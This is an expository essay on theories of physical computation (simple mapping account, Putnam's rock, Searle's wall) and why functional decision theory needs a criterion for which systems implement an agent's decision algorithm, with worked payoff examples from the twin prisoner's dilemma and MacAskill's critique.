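# Mechanistic and semantic accounts of physical computation, and which of them could tell a decision theorist what runs an agent's algorithm

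## What does functional decision theory need to know about physical systems?

A computation, as mathematicians study it, is an abstract rule for turning some symbols into others. Calculators, laptops and perhaps brains are physical systems that carry out computations. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation *implementation*, and they disagree about when it holds. Much of the debate grew out of the study of the mind, since many cognitive scientists think that thinking is a kind of computation, and that claim has little content without an account of which physical systems compute. Functional decision theory, a recent theory of rational choice, gives a second reason to care about implementation. An agent who follows it has to know which other objects are computing what she is computing, because her best choice may depend on the answer.

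In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose the theory as a rival to the two leading decision theories, causal and evidential. They introduce it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations.

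A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best expected effects. She defects because she can't affect what her twin does, and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had done, and her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too.

The functional decision theorist also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards her deliberation as working out a mathematical function, her *decision function*, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. She asks which output of that function would be best. Her twin is working out the same function, so if it returns "defect" they both defect and she gets $1,000, and if it returns "cooperate" they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. She does not consider defecting alone, because a function cannot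 return two values for one input.

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G whose arrows show what depends on what, and observations x. She chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

Here V is utility, E is expected value, and "do" means setting a variable by hand, recomputing whatever the arrows from it lead to, and leaving everything else unchanged. The variable FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's own decision function. A causal decision theorist uses almost the same formula but sets the variable for her physical act instead.

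The payoffs show that the agent's choice depends on the arrows in her graph. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. No arrow runs from the agent's physical act to her twin's, so the causal decision theorist holds p fixed. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p dollars and defecting is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she defects. The functional decision theorist sets the decision function, from which arrows run to both acts. For her, p is 1 if the function returns "cooperate" and 0 if it returns "defect", so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Without the arrow to the twin's act, she would defect too. Because the graph is an input to the formula, the agent has to draw that arrow herself, based on what she believes about the person in the other room.

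She is justified in drawing it because of a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, meaning that both would have behaved differently if its output had been different. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe such systems as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". When an agent imagines acting otherwise, Yudkowsky and Soares want her to vary "all and only" what depends on her decision function in this way, and to hold the rest fixed.

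The word "all" includes the twin. The word "only" excludes things that are merely correlated with the agent's choice, and this exclusion separates the theory from evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If she used an accurate model of how the agent decides, the functional decision theorist takes only the closed box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also contains a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor, knowing this, bases her prediction only on the agent's eye color. In that variant, the functional decision theorist takes both boxes. The two versions have the same money and boxes but differ in how the predictor makes her forecast.

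### Two calculators

The model example of subjunctive dependence is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. No signal passes between them, yet someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this agreement doesn't depend on the shared inventions from which all calculators on Earth descend. Calculators built on different sides of the universe, by humans and by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently, would also agree. The calculators' colours aren't linked in this way. Suppose one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

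The comparison is persuasive partly because nobody doubts what a calculator does. People built it to add, printed digits on its keys, and return it if it gets sums wrong. An agent looking for her own instances (the physical systems that compute her decision function) has no such help. In her case, the comparison depends heavily on two of its phrases.

Functional decision theory needs to know, among other things, when two physical systems compute the same function. A function assigns an output to every input in its domain, so two machines that agree on one sum may still compute different functions. If two calculators both give 7336 as the answer to a sum, a box with "7336" painted on its lid agrees with them. A machine that always cooperates will match an agent who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but she would be wrong to think that it would have defected if she had. Saying that two systems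 compute the same function is thus a claim about what they would do with inputs they may never receive. Even a working calculator does not strictly compute addition by this test. If it has an eight-digit display, it cannot show a nine-digit sum, so describing it as computing addition already idealises it.

The other phrase is "well-functioning". If one of the calculators displays 7337, it may have added badly, or it may have correctly computed another function that differs from addition for this input. Its circuits obeyed the laws of physics either way. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for errors, such as those caused by a cosmic ray striking the circuitry, and claim only that the outputs must agree insofar as the calculators make none. But calling an output an error requires a standard for what the calculator should have done. If "well-functioning" just means "returning the values of addition",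 then two well-functioning adders agree by definition, which doesn't help anyone find out which objects are adders. The phrase helps only if one can apply it without first assuming what the machine computes, perhaps by looking at what its builder intended, what its parts are for, or what its states stand for. Much of the dispute about physical computation is over where such a standard could come from and whether computation needs one. People are harder to judge than calculators because they have no specification, so it is unclear whether a twin who defects because she is tired is a faulty instance of the agent's function or a correct instance of another.

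Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that they speak of a logical object that decision-makers implement only to simplify the exposition, and that they "maintain agnosticism about the metaphysical status of computations, universals, logical objects, etc." A decision theorist can leave open whether the addition function exists outside space and time, but she cannot leave open which physical objects compute it, and answering the metaphysical question would not settle that. Platonists, who believe in abstract objects, and non-platonists both need an account of implementation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, platonists have to explain how a concrete system could implement an abstract object, while non-platonists have to explain how a concrete system could satisfy an abstract description in a way that makes it perform the computation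 described.

The theory's proponents acknowledge this gap, or one close to it. Pearl gave a philosophical account of how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. No one has given such an account for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

Functional decision theory also requires reasoning from impossible suppositions, and its proponents admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. Kocurek takes up this problem in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. It is easy to confuse with the problem of implementation. A logic of impossible suppositions would help an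 agent work out what follows if her function returns something else, but she would still have to know which physical things are computing the function. The philosopher William MacAskill bases an objection to the theory on the suspicion that there may be no fact of the matter about which things those are.

### Functions, algorithms and automata

In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians precisely defined what it means for a function to be computable by a fixed procedure. Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Their work founded the mathematical theory of abstract computation. Computation in physical systems is called *concrete* computation, and the theorems do not determine which physical systems perform it.

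A *function* pairs inputs with outputs. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step way of getting from one to the other, and different algorithms can compute the same function. One child might add 6288 and 1048 in columns, starting with 8 and 8 make 16, writing 6 and carrying 1, and continuing until she reaches 7336. Another might start at 6288 and count up 1048 times. Both methods compute the same function, addition, but nothing in the second corresponds to carrying a 1. The vision scientist David Marr made a similar distinction in the study of the brain. Williams (2023) recounts in *Implementation and Interpretation* that Marr wanted separate accounts of what a system computes, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how physical parts realise them.

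Writers on functional decision theory are not consistent about whether an agent and her twin share a function or an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) define subjunctive dependence by sameness of function, and they let their calculators differ in design. Levinstein and Soares write of agents as instantiating a decision *algorithm*. The difference does not matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twins reason alike step by step. It does matter if the agent faces a machine that looks up its choice in an enormous table, compiled in advance, that agrees with her decision function on every input. The machine computes the same function as the agent, but their algorithms have almost nothing in common. It therefore counts as an instance of her decision function under the 2017 definition, but not as an instance of her algorithm.

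Philosophers of implementation often work with a third kind of abstract object, the *finite state automaton*. It has finitely many states and a table showing which state follows which, given the input if there is one. One of the simplest has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step. A lamp that goes on and off at successive presses of a button seems to implement it, if each press counts as a step, and so does a retractable ballpoint pen. Automata are convenient here because the table specifies what to look for in the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as finding what has to be true for a physical transition from p1 to p2 to implement a computational transition from s1 to s2. A correspondence between the two sequences is the obvious candidate, though some philosophers have argued that if correspondence is enough, any sufficiently complex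 object implements a vast range of computations.

Implementing a computation is also different from having a computational model. Programmers can simulate a river or a planetary system, but it does not follow that the river computes anything. Similarly, even if a formula that predicts a firm's behaviour matched the agent's decision function in every case an economist had examined, that alone would not make the firm an instance of the function.

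### What an account of physical computation might settle

Philosophers have developed theories of physical computation to answer different questions. Some ask which systems compute at all. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, classes laptops, smartphones and nervous systems as computing, and stomachs, hurricanes and rocks as not computing. Others start with a system that everyone agrees is a computer and ask which computation it performs, such as addition or multiplication. A further question is when two systems, or two states, are computationally the same. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, proposes a restriction on the physical states that can implement computational states, partly to clarify what it takes for two physical states to implement the same computational state.

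Williams argues that conflating such questions has produced disagreements that are only apparent. On her reading, theorists who explain computation through the meaning of a system's states are mostly explaining which computation the system performs, while theorists who leave meaning out are explaining what it takes for a system to have a given computational structure, so someone could accept both accounts. Even if she is wrong about some of the authors she discusses, it makes sense to ask what each account was meant to explain before applying it to a decision problem it wasn't designed for.

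A decision theorist mainly needs to know whether two systems compute the same thing. What a rock computes matters to an agent's choice only if it is her decision function. She can also know that another system computes the same function as she does without being able to say what the function is. Two robots from one production line, with the same memories and surroundings, presumably compute the same thing on any account worth considering, and one of them could know this without being able to write the function down. But the agent may still need to know which computations a system performs. If every system performed exactly one, knowing which one each performed would tell her whether two systems computed the same thing. If a system can perform several, two systems may share one computation and differ in another, and she has to know which of them matters to her choice.

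Even an account that settled when two systems run the same algorithm would leave a decision theorist with work to do, because real twins and predictors seldom match the agent exactly. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a twin that runs the agent's algorithm or "a close approximation" of it, and lists a notion of similarity between algorithms among the things the theory still lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that a predictor's imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence between them but does not remove it. It is not obvious how to measure this similarity. Counting the inputs on which two functions agree is not enough, since a near-twin might match the agent on every problem except the one they face.

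## How could the choice of an implementation criterion change what an agent should do?

Nobody can measure how similar two systems' algorithms are unless each system runs a definite algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that physical systems do. He concludes that functional decision theory gives no definite advice, even in the problems its proponents use to argue for it.

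### The foreign calculator and the US economy

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that behaves in the same way, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the first displays 4 and the second displays −4. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the second calculator adds and then reverses the sign, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in the foreign land mark positive numbers with the sign and leave negative numbers unmarked, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about which description is right.

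His argument from this example has roughly these steps:

1. What a functional decision theorist should do depends on which physical processes run her algorithm, or a representation of it.
2. Which algorithm a process runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing makes one interpretation the correct one.
4. So there is no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore no fact about what she should do.

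In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take one box under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and both boxes under another. MacAskill expects the same difficulty for any account of when two processes run *similar* algorithms, or of when one process's output depends subjunctively on the other's.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. In the calculator story, how people in the foreign land use the sign could settle the interpretation. If shopkeepers there hand over four coins when the display reads −4, that is a fact about them, so the reading need not be arbitrary. A predictor's simulation also has a user. She puts $1,000,000 in the box after the simulation ends in some states and leaves the box empty after others, which is a reason to read the first group of states as "one box". A commenter on MacAskill's critique makes a similar point. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning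 that one can translate the states of either into states of the other and preserve the structure. An agent who outputs "one-box" can likewise be isomorphic to a simulation that outputs "une boite", and the commenter would use whichever translation is relevant to the problem.

Isomorphism alone is not enough for a decision theorist. Suppose the agent's twin runs the same program and presses the same button as she does, but the twin's buttons are wired the other way round: left means "cooperate" in the agent's room and "defect" in the twin's. If the agent cooperates because the two are isomorphic, she gets nothing. If she defects, the twin's press counts as cooperation and she gets $1,001,000. She therefore has to know how the twin's outputs match her own in their effect on the money. The wiring settles that here, but it is less clear what would settle it for a process that nobody built and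 whose output nobody reads.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers have conflated two problems. One is how to group a system's physical states and match the groups to abstract states. The calculators barely raise this problem, because everyone agrees which marks are on the displays and the only dispute is over what they mean. MacAskill's next argument does raise it.

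He grants that Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply would be a compelling account of when two processes run the same algorithm. But almost all accounts, he says, rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states. Many such mappings can exist, so a great many processes each run many algorithms at once. Suppose the physical process underlying some part of the US economy were isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. When she imagined her algorithm returning a different output, she would have to imagine the economy going differently too. That would probably change how good each option looked, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

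### The twin dilemma in numbers

The first of these arguments may imply that the agent has no definite instances of her algorithm, and the second that she has too many. Either result could cost her a lot of money in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperating is better by $999,000 if the twin is an instance of her decision function, and defecting is better by $1,000 if not. An agent who is unsure might try to avoid the philosophy by treating the twin's status as one more thing she doesn't know. Let c be her credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that the twin is an instance. As before, let p be the probability that the twin cooperates, now on the supposition that the twin is not an instance. Then

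value of cooperating = 1,000,000c + (1 − c) × 1,000,000p

value of defecting = 1,000c + (1 − c) × (1,000,000p + 1,000)

The difference is 1,000,000c − 1,000, which does not depend on p, so cooperation is better whenever c exceeds 0.001. An agent who thinks there is a one per cent chance that her twin is an instance should cooperate, because doing so raises her expected payoff by $9,000.

The threshold is this low because the payoffs are lopsided. Suppose mutual defection paid $900,000 and a lone defector received $1,900,000, with the other payoffs unchanged. Defecting would then bring an extra $900,000 whatever an independent twin did, and the agent would need a credence above 0.9 that her twin was an instance in order to cooperate. She would have to consider with some care whether it was.

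Credences also help with another of MacAskill's complaints. Suppose a process that merely correlates with the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem is changed, step by step, to be more like a predictor. At some step the advice must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Several commenters replied that every theory of choice has such switches. Someone choosing between two hotels will change her mind at some point if the price of the cheaper one keeps rising. But she switches when the two hotels are about equally attractive. Similarly, when an agent's credence rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011, cooperating goes from being worth $100 less than defecting to being worth $100 more. If a criterion gives only yes-or-no answers and the agent knows the answer, a small change in the twin can move that difference from −$1,000 to $999,000. This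 isn't absurd, since a small change such as cutting a wire can have large effects, but one would still like the criterion to explain why the change matters.

### Can an agent be unsure of something that isn't a fact?

A credence must be about something that is or isn't the case. Someone can be 30 per cent confident that it rained in Lisbon on a certain day in 1640 because it either rained or it didn't. MacAskill denies that there is any fact about whether the twin runs the agent's algorithm. If he is right, there is nothing for c to measure, and the calculation above does not apply to her problem.

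J. Robert G. Williams (not the Williams who writes on implementation) distinguishes uncertainty from indeterminacy in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). An agent decides under uncertainty when she doesn't know which outcome her act will have, and under indeterminacy when it is indeterminate which outcome it will have. A colour patch between red and orange, for example, may be neither definitely red nor definitely not red, and looking at it longer won't settle the question. In a draft of the paper, Williams considers an entirely selfish man, Alpha, who can make a small investment that would greatly benefit Omega. It is indeterminate whether Alpha survives as Omega. If MacAskill were right, the twin dilemma would be similar, since the agent could give up a sure $1,000 for a benefit she can count on only if an indeterminate relation holds.

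Philosophers disagree about what Alpha should do. Williams thinks that a rational agent resolves the indeterminacy by a random choice, which then constrains her later choices. Moss objects to his theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* and proposes alternatives, because she holds that no basic norm of rationality links what a person does at different times. If Williams is right, the agent in the twin dilemma may either count her twin as an instance or not. That would be awkward for a functional decision theorist, because two twins who each settled the matter at random might settle it differently, and then they would not be reasoning alike.

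An agent could instead assign credences to something that MacAskill would accept as a fact. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about how artificial agents could learn to deal with one another, contains a formal version of this idea. Its agents consider hypotheses about "functional similarities", such as that another agent's policy shares some of their own subroutines. An agent's expectations about its own actions then affect its expectations about the other agent's actions. The paper traces these linked beliefs to common causes and to the agent's uncertainty about them. Whether two programs came from the same code is an ordinary historical question, so a credence about it makes sense even if MacAskill is right about algorithms.

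A functional decision theorist isn't looking for common causes. The human and alien calculators compute the same function without any shared history, and a correlation that comes only from eye colour doesn't count. If she simply went by her linked beliefs, her approach would be close to evidential decision theory.

I think the best version of the credence reply is the more modest claim that the agent may be unsure whether MacAskill is right. Suppose she gives five per cent credence to the view that some fact about implementation makes her twin an instance of her algorithm, and she falls back on causal reasoning if there is no such fact. The expected value of cooperating is then $49,000 higher than that of defecting. Defecting would be better only if she were more than 99.9 per cent confident that her twin is not an instance, and few philosophers should be that confident about anything in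 this debate.

### When something else counts as an instance

Counting doubtful instances is dangerous, because it also lets in systems that have nothing to do with the agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory, summarises its rule in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". A spurious instance is therefore counted in the same way as the twin.

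Suppose that prices on a stock market happen to pass through states that match the steps of the agent's deliberation, with a rise at the close of trading corresponding to "defect" and a fall to "cooperate". She owns shares that would be worth $2,000,000 more after a rise. Under a permissive criterion, the market is an instance of her algorithm, so when she imagines her function returning "defect", she imagines both her twin defecting and prices rising. She expects defecting to bring $1,000 from the dilemma and $2,000,000 from the shares, compared with $1,000,000 for cooperating, so she defects. Her twin defects too, but her choice has no effect on prices, and she ends up with $999,000 less than if she had cooperated.

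The advice reverses whenever the spurious instance pays more than $999,000 for "defect". A million spurious instances worth one dollar each would have the same effect, which matters if MacAskill is right that such instances are very common. If a rise in the market were worth $10 billion to her, she would defect even if she thought there was only about a one in 10,000 chance that the market was an instance.

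While she knows nothing specific about the spurious instances, it seems reasonable for her to hope that they cancel out, with as many rewarding "cooperate" as "defect". But if she then discovered that a particular market matched her deliberation, she would have to change her mind about her twin because of a coincidence that should not matter to her.

### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, who counts himself a functional decision theorist, calls these objections a big challenge in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He points to simplified formal models in which something like the theory is well defined, including one where an agent works out what is possible from what it can prove. Those models mostly help with impossible suppositions. Someone who writes down a formal model has already decided where the agent's algorithm appears in it, so the model can't show how to find the algorithm in a brain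 or a market.

Demski also observes that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective. The hypothetical scenarios that a functional decision theorist considers might be subjective in the same way. He gives this argument little weight because he thinks more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

Demski's main reply is that he has two other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. The first is anthropic reasoning, which deals with what a person should believe when she might be any of several observers. If some of those observers could be copies of her inside a computer, she needs to know which processes contain a copy. The second is his computational view of the mind. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what is being computed, not on the material doing the computing.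 Someone who denies that there are facts about computation has to give up this view.

This reply suggests that accepting MacAskill's position means giving up other widely held views, but it doesn't show that the position is false. Many philosophers already reject computational theories of mind and could agree with him without changing their views. It is also unclear whether a single fact could serve all of these purposes. The machine with the enormous lookup table computes the agent's decision function, yet few people would expect it to suffer. Consciousness may depend on how a system computes a function, while the twin dilemma depends only on which function it computes.

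Demski agrees with MacAskill that it is a problem if an account implies that very many processes run very many algorithms. He regards this as one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and says that "a successful account should not have this property".

### What a usable criterion has to do

A usable criterion must therefore exclude spurious instances like the stock market, but it must also include real instances in other materials. A criterion on which only human brains compute human decision functions would exclude every market, but it would also exclude a twin running on silicon. An agent who relied on it would defect against that twin and lose $999,000, as she did when she counted the market. Some real instances are quite unlike the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares let a predictor represent her in a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper.

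The criterion also has to determine which function a system computes. The twin with the rewired buttons shows why it isn't enough for two systems to compute the same function once the labels are swapped. The agent can't look for other instances of her own function unless something determines which function that is. Kocurek points out that most people can't discover by introspection which decision algorithm they use, and that the theory's proponents say little about what a decision algorithm is.

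An implementation criterion also has to allow for some errors. Suppose the twin computes the agent's function but presses the wrong button one time in ten. Cooperating is then worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000, so the agent should cooperate. The same holds for any error rate below 49.95 per cent. If a single error disqualified the twin, the agent would defect and lose most of the $900,000. But if the criterion allowed any number of errors, a machine that always defects would count as a cooperator that always presses the wrong button.

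Lastly, the agent must be able to apply the criterion before she decides. If an instance were any system that ends up doing what she does, she would have to know her choice before she could find the instances she needs to consider in making it. A theorist can fall into a similar circle by adopting whichever criterion makes cooperation the right choice. Theorists can fairly test a criterion against clear cases, such as a twin who matches the agent neuron for neuron. But a criterion supported only by the verdicts that functional decision theorists already wanted can't help anyone who is unsure whether to cooperate.

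## Why does an unrestricted mapping let every object run every computation?

MacAskill's worry about the US economy depends on an old and natural account of implementation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed it in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the *simple mapping account*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if two conditions hold:

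(i) There is a mapping from the states that a physical description ascribes to S to the states that C defines.

(ii) For each transition s1 → s2 in C, if S enters a state that the mapping pairs with s1, it next enters a state paired with s2.

The first condition needs a small change, because a physical object usually has a continuum of possible states, while an automaton has only finitely many. Most writers therefore map groups of physical states onto computational states and leave some physical states unmapped. Engineers group states in this way when they treat a range of voltages as a 1.

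The account is permissive because it lets any physical states be grouped together, and because the "if" in its second condition is a material conditional. Such a conditional is false only if S enters a state that maps onto s1 and then enters one that doesn't map onto s2. If S never enters a state that maps onto s1, the condition holds automatically.

### A rock in the sun

The encyclopedia illustrates the account with a rock that warms up in the morning sun, passing through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. We can compare it to an automaton that switches between 0 and 1 at every step. If we map T and T+2 onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton, 0101. By the simple mapping account, the rock has therefore run the automaton.

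The rock also ran other computations that morning. If T is grouped with T+3 and the other two temperatures stay separate, the rock has completed one cycle of a three-state machine. Four temperatures can be grouped in fifteen ways, and seven of them match some machine in which every state has a fixed successor. The other eight don't. For example, grouping T with T+1 and T+2 with T+3 gives 0011, which no such two-state machine can produce, because 0 would need two different successors.

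So four temperatures allow several computations but not all of them. For instance, they can't match a run that visits five different states. Putnam found a way around such limits.

### Putnam's construction

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the computational theory of mind that he had helped to found. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock or a chair. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof in detail before criticising it. It goes roughly as follows:

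1. Choose an object, such as a rock, and a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07. At each instant the rock is in some *maximal state*, meaning its total physical condition in perfect detail.
2. Assume that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice. Putnam defends this on the ground that light and gravity from some natural clock reach every ordinary object and keep changing it.
3. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s1 be the collection of all the maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on up to s7. No two collections overlap, because no maximal state recurs.
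4. Choose any automaton without inputs or outputs, and write down the states it goes through in seven steps. Putnam's example alternates between two states, so it goes ABABABA.
5. For each machine state, collect the physical states the rock was in whenever the machine needed to be in that state, and join them with "or". The rock is in state *a* if it is in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7, and in state *b* if it is in s2 or s4 or s6.
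6. Map *a* onto A and *b* onto B. The rock goes through *abababa*, so under the mapping it goes through ABABABA.

The choice of automaton makes no difference to the method. The same seven minutes also serve for a machine that cycles through three states, P, Q and R:

| Minute beginning | Physical state | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
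| 12:02 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | P |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Q |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | R |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | P |

A longer run only requires dividing the time into shorter intervals. The general conclusion is that every sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation, a view philosophers call *unlimited pancomputationalism*.

According to Chalmers, the state *a* keeps the same meaning from minute to minute. The collection s1 is a fixed set of possible arrangements of the rock's matter, and Putnam uses the clock only to pick it out. A more natural objection is that *a* isn't a real state, because its members have nothing in common except that they occurred in the right minutes. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would block the argument, and he looks for the mistake instead in how the rock would have behaved under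 different conditions.

The proof assumes little about physics. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out and let some object return to an earlier state, but the result would still cover every object that doesn't. Putnam also argues that the rock's being in *a* causes it to go into *b*. Chalmers rejects this argument, but the simple mapping account doesn't require causes, so the construction still satisfies it. The proof does rely heavily on the freedom to choose the mapping after the event. Writing the mapping down requires knowing both the rock's history and the machine's run, so nobody could use the rock to find out what the machine will do. Jack Copeland objects to the construction for much the same reason.

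The proof also covers only one run. An automaton's table may contain a rule for going from C to D even if the machine never reaches C in the seven steps. The rock then has no states that correspond to C. A defender of the construction can assign C any physical condition that the rock never entered, and the second clause of the simple mapping account holds automatically. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the more cautious claim that every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states in a single run, over a finite time.

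### What the construction does to a decision problem

Automata without inputs matter to a functional decision theorist, even though a decision function takes inputs. In a dilemma that she faces once, she receives all her inputs before she starts to deliberate, so her deliberation is a run without inputs. It starts in a state that already includes the payoffs and what she knows about her twin, and it ends in "cooperate" or "defect". If a stock market passes through enough different physical states while she deliberates, Putnam's method supplies a mapping on which the market has run her algorithm too.

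Suppose she will cooperate. The mapping then pairs the market's final state with "cooperate". To follow functional decision theory, she must also consider what the market would be doing if her algorithm returned "defect". The market never enters a "defect" state, so Putnam's method doesn't determine which state that would be. One mapping can assign "defect" to a boom and another can assign it to a crash. If she owns shares that would gain $2,000,000 in a boom and lose as much in a crash, defecting looks very good on one mapping and very bad on the other. The simple mapping account allows both mappings, so she gets no consistent advice, whereas in the earlier market example she got bad advice because one spurious instance outweighed her twin.

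### Inputs and outputs

Putnam doesn't claim that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs, whose next state depends on both the present state and an input. He thinks people usually can't match physical inputs and outputs to abstract ones as freely as they can match internal states, because their purposes restrict the matching. For example, a calculator's keys and display have settled uses, which limit the inputs and outputs people can match them to.

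Putnam argues instead for a weaker result, about any system that already has the right inputs and outputs. Its internal states form a sequence, as the rock's did. We can pair each of them with the internal state that the automaton would be in at that point, given the inputs so far, and join the physical states with "or" as before. According to Putnam, the system then implements *every* one of the infinitely many automata with the same input-output behaviour.

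Chalmers shows how strange this is with two machines. One returns zero whatever number it receives. The other searches exhaustively to find out whether the number is prime, showing zero throughout the search, and then returns zero whether or not it is prime. The two have the same input-output behaviour, so Putnam's result implies that a simple box that always shows zero is also testing for primes.

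Putnam was mainly interested in what this meant for the mind. Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states are organised, while behaviourists think it depends only on dispositions to behave. If every system with the right behaviour has every internal organisation that could produce it, the two views amount to the same thing. According to Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition*, people and rocks would then differ only in the kinds of inputs and outputs they can handle.

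Putnam's weaker result is much less troubling for a decision theorist who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, cares only about the function. To such a theorist, it doesn't matter if a system that gives the agent's output for every input also runs a thousand other algorithms for the same function. The result matters more to someone who, like Levinstein and Soares, speaks of running the same *algorithm*, because it implies that even the enormous lookup table runs the agent's algorithm. The same-function and same-algorithm definitions would then count the same systems as instances.

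This protection has two weak points. The first is that something has to determine what counts as an input or output. A decision theorist can't require the same physical inputs and outputs as the agent's, because she wants to count a predictor's simulation as running the agent's algorithm, and that simulation may take in a data file and return a line of text. But if she lets any physical state count as an input or output, a rock again counts as running every computation. Shagrir notes that Putnam's original argument extends more naturally to machines with inputs and outputs if those inputs and outputs are defined only by their roles, since one can then treat them much like internal states.

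The second weak point is the word "every", which in the simple mapping account covers only the inputs a system actually receives. In a one-off dilemma, that is a single input. Suppose the agent faces a machine whose button has jammed at "cooperate". The machine counts as an instance of her function if she cooperates, because it has then matched her behaviour on the only input, but not if she defects. She therefore can't tell whether it is an instance until she has chosen. She needs an account that also covers what the machine would have done with other inputs.

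### The pail and the wall

Two other well-known examples support similar conclusions in different ways. The older one is Ian Hinckfuss's, from the 1970s, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. A pail of water standing in the sun contains a vast number of microscopic processes. Hinckfuss suggested that this activity might, "simply by chance", run a human being's program for a short time, given suitable correlations between events in the water and the program's states. His example relies on complexity and luck, whereas Putnam's rock needs no luck because Putnam can write a mapping to fit whatever the rock does.

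John Searle claims that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word-processing program. His main reason is different from Putnam's, although people often mention the wall and the rock together. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he asks whether the brain is a computer, separately from whether the mind is a program. His answer depends on the idea that nothing in physics makes a physical state a symbol. In The New York Review of Books he summarises this as "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", where syntax means the formal rules for handling symbols. Voltages in a laptop count as 0s and 1s because people treat them that way, and Searle thinks an observer could treat the molecules in a wall as symbols too.

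Putnam's argument doesn't need an observer, because any mapping between the rock and the automaton exists whether or not anyone thinks of it. He thinks computation is trivial because mappings are so abundant, whereas Searle thinks it is trivial because it depends on interpretation.

The two arguments therefore need different answers. A rule against gerrymandered groups of states would stop Putnam's construction, but Searle could accept the rule and still say that the remaining groups are symbols only for someone who uses them as symbols. Williams similarly distinguishes trivialising the conditions for having a computational structure from trivialising the conditions for saying which computation a system performs, and argues that each problem needs its own solution. MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory contains something like both arguments. His foreign calculator example is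 closer to Searle's point about interpretation, and his remark about the economy is closer to Putnam's point about mappings.

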